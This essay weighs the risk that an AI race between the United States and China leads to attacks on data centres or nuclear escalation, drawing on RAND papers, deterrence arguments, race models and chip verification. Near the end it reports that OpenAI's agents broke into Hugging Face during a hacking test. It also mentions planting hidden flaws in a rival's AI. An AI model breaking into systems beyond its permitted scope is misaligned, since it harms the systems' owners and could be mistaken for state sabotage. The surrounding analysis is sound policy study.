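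The reply from Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, illustrates how such a war could grow. He wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets in the United States, not only against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. Hu does not decide policy, and he said that he was trying to deter a war. But a government that had lost its most important AI centres would be under heavy pressure to retaliate in a similar way. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so the victim might think the attack was broader than the attacker intended.

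The attacker might then use nuclear weapons against the AI programme itself. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might hope to keep a war limited even after using tactical nuclear weapons. Delaney considers high-altitude explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and electronics across a continent and set AI development back by years. Neither attack would aim at the victim's ability to retaliate. But the pulse could also disrupt warning and communications, and the victim would have only minutes to decide whether a disarming strike was coming.

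Long-range missiles raise a similar problem even when they carry conventional explosives, because the defender cannot tell from radar what kind of warhead is coming. A conventional war could also turn nuclear if one side lost radars or communications that its nuclear forces needed.

A state planning to attack a rival's data centres might too want a disarming strike, to destroy the rival's nuclear forces first, if it expected nuclear retaliation. China could not do this while American submarines remained hidden, and even the United States could not be sure of destroying all of China's smaller arsenal.

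If four steps on such a path each had a one-in-four chance of following the last, the chance of completing all four would be about 0.4 percent. In a crisis each step would probably be more likely, and the chances would rise together. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Delaney notes that an attack on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over the island. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were behind in the race regularly went to war with the leader. The game is weak evidence of how often such wars would occur, because players who know it is about a race for decisive power have already accepted a premise that real leaders may not believe.

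### Why the attack might never come

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) list four things a government would consider in deciding whether to attack: how large and sudden a shift in power to expect, how well an attack would work, what it would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival was coming anyway.

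As a rough illustration of how these factors combine, suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival's AI project will leave it helpless, and it counts either that outcome or a nuclear war as a loss of 100. Attacking the project would have an 80 percent chance of stopping it and a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If the project survives and there is no nuclear war, the state faces the same danger as before.

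| Case | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 30 | 25 | Attack |
| The state puts the danger at 15 percent | 15 | 22 | Wait |
| The attack has only a 40 percent chance of stopping the project | 30 | 34 | Wait |
| The risk of nuclear war is 30 percent | 30 | 34 | Wait |

A moderate change in any one of these numbers is enough to make waiting better. This fits the conclusion in the abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One likely reason is that a state with AGI already knows what AGI can do, while a state without it must act on a forecast. Their finding is consistent with Bas and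 Coe's model, in which the attacker is usually a leader that sees the laggard catching up.

The most common reason to doubt that such an attack would happen is that leaders may not believe in the danger. Rendall and his co-authors expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to it. However, opinions can change quickly once a technology has visible effects. Rendall and his co-authors think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that experts who convince leaders that AI will be enormously powerful may help them prepare for it, but may also make them readier to attack.

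Even a leader who believes in the danger may not know when to act. A missile launch is a single event, whereas AI improves gradually. If a country adds 10 percent to its computing power every month, no month looks very different from the last, but after two years it has almost ten times as much. Delaney replies that an unclear threshold can still deter. NATO countries do not announce exactly when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if they never did. A state could also start with small acts of sabotage to make its limits clear. But Russian pilots know where the border is, while a company that trains a larger model may not know that it has crossed a limit set by Beijing.

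The attack might also fail if the leader spreads its computing among many sites or moves it underground. In the table, cutting the chance of success from 80 to 40 percent is enough to prevent the attack. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and hardened data centres for this reason, but Delaney notes that most computing power is still concentrated in places that are easy to hit. An attacker might also plant hidden flaws in a rival's AI, or merely claim to have done so, which might deter the rival from using it for military purposes.

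People who want MAIM to work would have to recommend leaving data centres vulnerable to sabotage. Delaney explains that this might mean building them in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor the work and interfere without using bombs. If defences could stop hackers but not missiles, a frightened rival might go straight to missiles. Hardening is therefore safest when it also protects against heavier attacks, or when the rival has some other reason to feel secure.

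The strongest deterrent to such an attack is the rival's nuclear arsenal. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research. Burdette and Demelash share this doubt, as do Wildeford and Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably would not work. But Rendall and his co-authors also point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union gain what looked like a major advantage. Kennedy still rejected an air strike, so the comparison supports both sides of the argument.

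A state that is behind can usually take a less drastic step than starting a war, such as stealing the leader's models or building its own. As long as it expects to be only a few months behind, it has little reason to attack. These options are less useful to Russia, which cannot compete with the United States in AI the way China can. Delaney thinks Russia may therefore have more reason to interfere.

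The leader can also try to make an attack unnecessary. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller sorts the possible measures into protecting AI projects, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. Retaliation is hard to threaten when the victim may not know who carried out the sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise proposes restraint, assurance and resilience in place of MAIM's threats. Reassurance is difficult because the leader cannot easily prove that it will keep its promises. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI's basic instructions that it must not help to overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would accept such a limit. A rival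 would also have to trust that nobody could rewrite the instructions.

### Whether it helps to know who is ahead

Fear of falling behind could make a government reckless even if it never considers an attack. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a kind of "preemption" in which a state rushes to deploy an unfinished and unsafe AGI before its rival can deploy one. Researchers have modelled this temptation and found that more information is not always safer, contrary to a common assumption.

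In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine teams that differ in skill and choose how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care equals the probability that the world avoids a disaster.

In a simple example, two competing teams each have a skill level anywhere from 0 to 1, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, each chooses a level of care that leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. If both teams know both levels, the leader takes only as much care as it can while still being sure of winning. With a lead of 0.9, it can reduce the risk to 10 percent, but with a lead of 0.1, it has to accept a risk of 90 percent. The average lead is one-third, so the average risk is 67 percent, which is higher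 than when neither team knows the skill levels.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied races in which a small lead does not guarantee victory. They found that information about a rival leads teams to cut corners if it shows they are close together, but allows them to be careful if it shows they are far apart. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive.

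In both models, the disaster is an accident with unsafe AI. Neither includes an attack on a rival, let alone a nuclear war, and a large, visible gap may affect the risks of accident and attack very differently. It gives the leader time to be careful, but it also gives the laggard reason to fear that it will soon be at the leader's mercy. A close race reduces that fear but increases the temptation to neglect safety.

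Kreps is more hopeful about the role of information. She argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may assume the worst. Faster progress would shorten this period. She also expects AGI to help governments predict how others would react in a crisis. Her argument depends on governments and competing companies being able to see one another's test results, use of computing power and other rough signs of progress.

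Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. He and Kreps also differ about timing. In 2025 Kreps assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments decide.

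Models of preventive war provide another objection to Kreps. In these models, bargaining fails over large, rapid shifts in power that everyone can see coming, and uncertainty about a shift can be a reason to wait. Faster and more visible progress might stop a government from attacking over a rival's imaginary lead, but it could give a government that really was falling behind a clearer reason to act. Kreps's case is therefore strongest when the true gap is small and the parties overestimate it.

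### Checking the chips

Information would be more useful as part of an agreement to hold back. Supporters of racing tend to treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with scores. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. The state does better by racing whatever the rival does.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the dangers of a race turn it into a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above about 11 percent. The scores are only illustrations, but they explain why the two groups value verification so differently. A state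 with proof that its rival had stopped would also stop in the trust dilemma, but would still prefer to race in the prisoner's dilemma.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one way a state could prove to rivals how its AI chips are being used. An extra processor, sealed in with each chip, would confirm what the chip had been doing and could block forbidden uses. Rivals would have to trust the design, so they might develop it together or fit two processors, one made by each side, which would shut the chip down if the processors disagreed.

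Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of the finished chips. If they examined one in a thousand, a country that slipped in 1,000 altered chips would have a 63 percent chance of being caught, and one that slipped in 3,000 a 95 percent chance. Sampling would work better against a secret project to train a large model than against theft, because a thief might need to tamper with only one device to extract a finished model. A country could also use chips it had stockpiled before the agreement, or make new ones in secret. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a register of chips and factories, and they expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for violations.

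Such a system could correct a false belief that a rival was training a huge model in secret. It would provide much less information about what a permitted model could do to a nuclear command network. Nobody has yet built such a system on the scale an agreement between the United States and China would need.

For now the United States and China have little more than an agreement to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed limits on dangerous AI in May 2026 and agreed to continue. After their summit in September, the United States announced a formal dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two leaders discussed AI again in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details.

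An incident channel could be useful because AI can now cause an attack that no government ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. If agents like these broke into a Chinese data centre, China might mistake the break-in for the start of a sabotage campaign. An American official could use the channel to explain what had happened and offer evidence, such as the agents' records. But a government that really was carrying out sabotage would have reason to give the same explanation, so Chinese experts would need to be able to check the evidence themselves.
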